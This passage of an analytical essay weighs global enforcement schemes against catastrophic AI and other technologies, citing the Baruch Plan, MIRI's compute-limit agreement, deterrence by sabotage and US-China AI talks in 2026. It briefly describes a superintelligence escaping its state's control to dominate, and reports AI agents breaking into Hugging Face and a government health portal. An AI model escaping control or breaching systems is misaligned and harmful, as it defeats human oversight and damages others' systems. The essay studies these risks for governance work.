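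Reducing the power gradually also avoids the danger of ending it suddenly. If an enforcement power had kept every country from fighting for fifty years and then suddenly stopped, the first government to rearm might dominate the rest.

### Lock-in without a global power

Refusing to create a global power would not prevent lock-in either. Finnveden and colleagues count human extinction as a form of lock-in, since it permanently ends every other possibility. They also argue that if the world has a fixed chance each year of entering some permanent state, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance passes one half after about 700 years. Some lasting protection may be necessary to stop someone else from locking in something worse.

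Early advantages have sometimes lasted a very long time without any world government. MacAskill gives the example of Russia, whose territory grew about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900. Russia has been through several political upheavals since then but remains powerful, largely because of that land.

AI could make an early lead much more valuable. When two economies grow exponentially at the same constant rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. MacAskill gives a toy example, not a forecast, in which the growth rate itself rises and the ratio widens. Suppose an economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*²), and one country is one unit of time ahead of another on this path. The leader's economy is then e^(2*t* + 1) times as large, which is about 2.7 times at the start, 20 times after one unit of time and nearly 150 times after two. A leader could also claim resources in space,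 where it might be very hard to dislodge.

A dominant democracy would not necessarily be safe. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour. It suggests developing AGI through a multilateral project, or giving democracies other than the United States a larger role in making AI chips. Either measure might prevent one country from dominating, without the need for a body that could use force everywhere.

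This is a strong argument against doing nothing, but it supports only some kinds of global power. A body that policed only laboratories would not stop a superpower from taking control of the world. Any body able to stop the superpower would itself be dominant, and the superpower might well have founded it.

The comparison also depends on how far ahead people look. Suppose the world has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a bad lock-in without a global power. Creating the power carries an immediate 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, but otherwise reduces the yearly risk to 0.02 per cent. After 50 years, the total risk is about 5 per cent without the power and 11 per cent with it. The two are equal after roughly 130 years, and by 200 years the risk is about 18 per cent without the power and 14 per cent with it. It would be better to wait if people could use the first century to find a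 safer way to reduce the yearly risk.

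## Who could set it up, and whether the major powers would accept it

The founders of a global enforcement body would decide who had to obey it. They could be many governments acting by treaty, a few of the strongest governments, or a single dominant state, which Bostrom thinks would be enough in principle.

### Three routes

| Route | Who has to obey | Who would probably be exempt | Claim to legitimacy |
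|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Countries that join | Countries that stay out, and founders with a veto | Each member's government has agreed |
| Coalition of the strongest | Everyone the coalition can pressure | Coalition members and their close allies | Rivals have agreed with one another |
| One dominant state | Everyone else | The dominant state | Results, if it gets them |

A treaty has the strongest claim to legitimacy, although some governments that sign treaties don't represent their own people. But a treaty doesn't bind a country that refuses to join, and powerful countries can write exceptions for themselves. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids all the others from having them. India and Pakistan never joined and built their own.

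A coalition can act sooner because fewer governments have to agree. In 2003 the United States and ten other countries started the Proliferation Security Initiative to intercept shipments connected with weapons of mass destruction. It has no treaty or headquarters. More than 100 countries have endorsed it, but China has never joined. In October 2003, Germany and Italy diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges. Libya gave up its nuclear programme two months later, though officials have disagreed about how much credit the initiative deserves.

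Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is probably the best precedent for one state enforcing a narrow ban worldwide. Between 1808 and 1860 the Royal Navy captured about 1,600 slave ships and freed about 150,000 people. Britain persuaded many governments to allow searches of their ships, but it also seized Brazilian ships without permission, and in 1850 its warships entered Brazilian ports. Brazil banned the trade that year. The United States, which Britain did not want to fight, refused searches until 1862, so slave traders flew the American flag. Slavers took well over two million people from Africa in that period, so the strongest navy in the world freed fewer than one in ten. The campaign may have deterred other voyages, but it fell far short of the near-perfect interception that Bostrom's worst case requires.

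AI could make one state far more dominant than Victorian Britain was. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace the anarchy between states with a hierarchy. They think racing to reach that position would be very dangerous, because at most one country can win, and it might not be the one that started the race. Rivals who expect to lose may go to war before the race is decided. And if the winner loses control of its superintelligence, the AI might end up at the top of the hierarchy.

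Such a lead also might not bring dominance. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that other countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the leading state could police weak countries but not its nuclear rivals, much as Britain could police Brazil but not the United States.

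### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to hand the whole technology to an international authority. The plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, an American diplomat. The committee's scientific advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspectors could not safely police rival national nuclear programmes. A country could run a lawful enrichment plant for years and then use it to make bombs, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions.

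They proposed that no country should run such a plant. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and would own and operate every plant that made material for bombs. Countries could still do less dangerous work under licence, such as medical research with radioactive tracers. This would make inspection much simpler, because any mine or enrichment plant that the authority did not control would be illegal, whatever its owner intended. The advisers also wanted the authority to spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and would have plants on their own territory.

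Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman chose to present the plan, added penalties to it. In June 1946 he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that a country that broke the rules must face swift and certain punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system was working.

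Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed reversing the order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and each would then punish violations under its own laws. He rejected any change to the veto, and Soviet officials attacked the authority's ownership of mines and plants as interference in their country's economy. They also expected to be outvoted. That December, the commission approved the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

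The disagreement over timing would have been hard to settle even between governments that trusted each other more. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and stopped its research while the United States still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he might have refused any plan that kept him from getting one.

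The fight over the veto may have mattered less. Acheson thought Baruch's demand to remove it was a mistake, because punishing a great power for building nuclear weapons would mean war whatever the voting rules were. Removing the veto would not have given the authority an army able to defeat the Soviet Union, and the demand gave the Soviet government an easy reason to refuse.

The plan's failure is discouraging for supporters of an emergency-only power. The plan covered a single technology, most governments supported it, and bombs had shown the danger by destroying cities the year before. It still failed, because the country it most needed to bind did not accept it. Some people then considered using force to get the same result. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it kept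 refusing international control. The United States did not make the threat.

### A council of two

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an AI agreement that avoids the dispute over voting. Its Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, so neither could outvote the other, and could later admit other powerful countries. Each would also gather its own evidence that the other was complying, so neither would have to trust neutral inspectors.

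The agreement would limit the computing used to train a model, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations:

- Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the agreement would allow. No one could train a new model on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues expect the ban to last until researchers solve alignment, which could take decades.

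Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips by tracing sales, monitoring electricity use, listening to whistleblowers and making surprise inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Running at half their top speed, 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. Someone who secretly linked a hundred such clusters could reach the upper threshold in about a week, if the links did not slow the work down. Inspectors would therefore have to find most of the world's small clusters as well as the big data centres.

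Limits on computing would become less effective as researchers found more efficient methods, so the agreement would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues would restrict work that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, and inspectors would interview scientists to check compliance. This monitoring would be much broader than counting chips, because a new algorithm can begin as an idea written in a notebook.

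The founders would first try to attract other countries with security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses. Countries that refused would face sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt a project to build superintelligence if nothing else stopped it. Scher and colleagues argue that the coalition needs this power over countries outside it. By their estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

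The proposed system would start as a coalition of the strongest countries and is meant to become a treaty. Most countries would join a system that two others had designed and could change without them. Scher and colleagues defend this on the grounds that it reflects who has the power to build advanced AI and that a small council could adapt the rules more quickly. They acknowledge that it creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the risk would be lower than it is now. One possible pathway is that both governments would have a lawful reason to question researchers and would decide between them which research was too dangerous to allow.

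They also admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Their comparison of the risks depends heavily on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and doubt that AI companies will solve alignment in time. Someone who expects companies to solve it in time would find the same risk of authoritarianism much harder to accept.

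If China or the United States broke the agreement, the council could do little about it. The other country would have to tolerate the breach, resume its own work or try to stop the offender by force.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation and named it "Plan A" to make clear that it was not a forecast. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Governments around the world also negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production.

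World output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and a "Citizen's Dividend" spreads the gains so that the average person's wealth grows by about as much. A dividend would keep a few companies or governments from taking all the new wealth. It would do less to spread power, because people who no longer earn a living from their work would depend on whoever paid the dividend.

A reader of *AI 2040* praised its detail but thought it took the politics for granted. By 2028, American leaders would have to believe that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy can't be separated from China policy. The reader thought most politicians saw AI and China as unrelated subjects, and that a typical presidential candidate would find the idea of superintelligence absurd.

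The reader also asked why the American government would leave AI in private hands. The government has legal powers to direct industry and has nationalized companies before. If voters were frightened of AI, candidates might compete to offer the most drastic remedy. The reader cited the national ban on alcohol as an example of how drastic American policy can be. The reader thought the government would not let companies own superintelligence if it believed in it, and would have no reason to make a deal with China if it did not.

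This objection is serious, but its second half is too strong. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence could still want a deal because it fears AI-assisted hacking or bioterrorism. The first half points to a trade-off. If each government owned its country's AI projects, it could promise more reliably to limit them, and the other side would have fewer owners to watch. But each government would also directly control the most powerful AI in its country, which MacAskill fears could let leaders make their power permanent.

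### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a threat of sabotage that requires no agreement between rivals. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would have two reasons to sabotage the attempt. The country might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Each government therefore has reason not to try, because it expects the others to sabotage its work.

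No government has to consent to this arrangement, so it avoids the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. It binds any country whose data centres a rival can sabotage. The countries strong enough to do this decide when to do it, and their only claim to legitimacy is self-defence.

Governments would also have to judge correctly what a rival was doing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like aircraft or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often misleading. They add that a secret cyberattack could leave a country weaker than it realizes, so two countries could go to war, each confident of winning. As an illustration, if two rivals each had a 5 per cent chance per year of mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for domination, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten years would be about 64 per cent.

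Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to reduce this danger by announcing in advance how they would respond to different provocations, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. Letting rivals see more would probably need its own agreement, and could lead gradually towards the kind of inspections that Scher and colleagues propose.

### What would carry over to small groups

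All three proposals are designed mainly for projects that need thousands of expensive chips and the support, or at least the tolerance, of a government. The biologist with the airport virus needs neither. Limiting quantity works for chips but would do little to control a virus, because a tiny sample can be grown into a large one.

The idea behind the Atomic Development Authority might carry over better. If only a few licensed companies were allowed to make DNA, as Bostrom suggests, an unlicensed synthesis machine would be evidence of a crime, and inspectors would not have to guess what its owner intended. The rule would be simple to enforce only if very few people had a legitimate need for their own machine, but many laboratories already have one, so a total ban would interfere with a lot of ordinary research.

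Confidential interviews and whistleblower protection could also help, since any sizeable secret programme involves people who know about it. They would have been useful against the Soviet biological weapons programme and perhaps against Aum Shinrikyo, but would be much less useful against one person working alone.

The threat of sabotage would not deter a zealot, who has no data centre to lose, but powerful countries could use it against a government that shelters zealots. In 2001 the United States demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden, and invaded Afghanistan when they refused. The invasion soon removed the government, but American forces took almost ten years to find bin Laden, who had crossed into Pakistan. Action that slow can punish a group or prevent its next attack, but it could not stop someone who was about to release a virus.

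Agreement between the United States and China may be the most useful thing to carry over. Neither gains if a terrorist starts a pandemic, so they should find it easier to agree on preventing such an attack than on limiting their own AI. In May 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two governments would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

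### What governments had agreed by the end of November 2026

The talks have since led to a dialogue on AI, which held its first session in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical and don't mention inspections, limits or penalties.

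An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese power grid, the Chinese government might mistake it for an American attack.

The channel would need a good deal of preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share, and would need technical staff to share them. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account belonging to China's state broadcaster, similarly says in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two governments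 should define what counts as a major risk, set deadlines for reporting, and decide what should happen if one of them fails to report.

Such a channel can be fragile, as military contacts between China and the United States show. China suspended a hotline between them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen it, but they have used it little. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss how to communicate better in a crisis, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

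Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The promise extends one that Xi and President Biden made in 2024 about the use of nuclear weapons. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the military promise would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

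The two governments had scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Public reports up to 28 November do not show whether it took place. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. In an opinion piece for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that they also discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

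The United States and China still compete despite their cooperation. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He thinks one obstacle is that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. The Soviet Union was in much the same position with nuclear weapons in 1946.

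In the United States, the main step has been a voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it does not bind other governments.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the effects of AI, and a regular dialogue in which all member states can take part. Neither can inspect a laboratory or order anyone to stop work. Only the Security Council could impose such powers on every country, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan.
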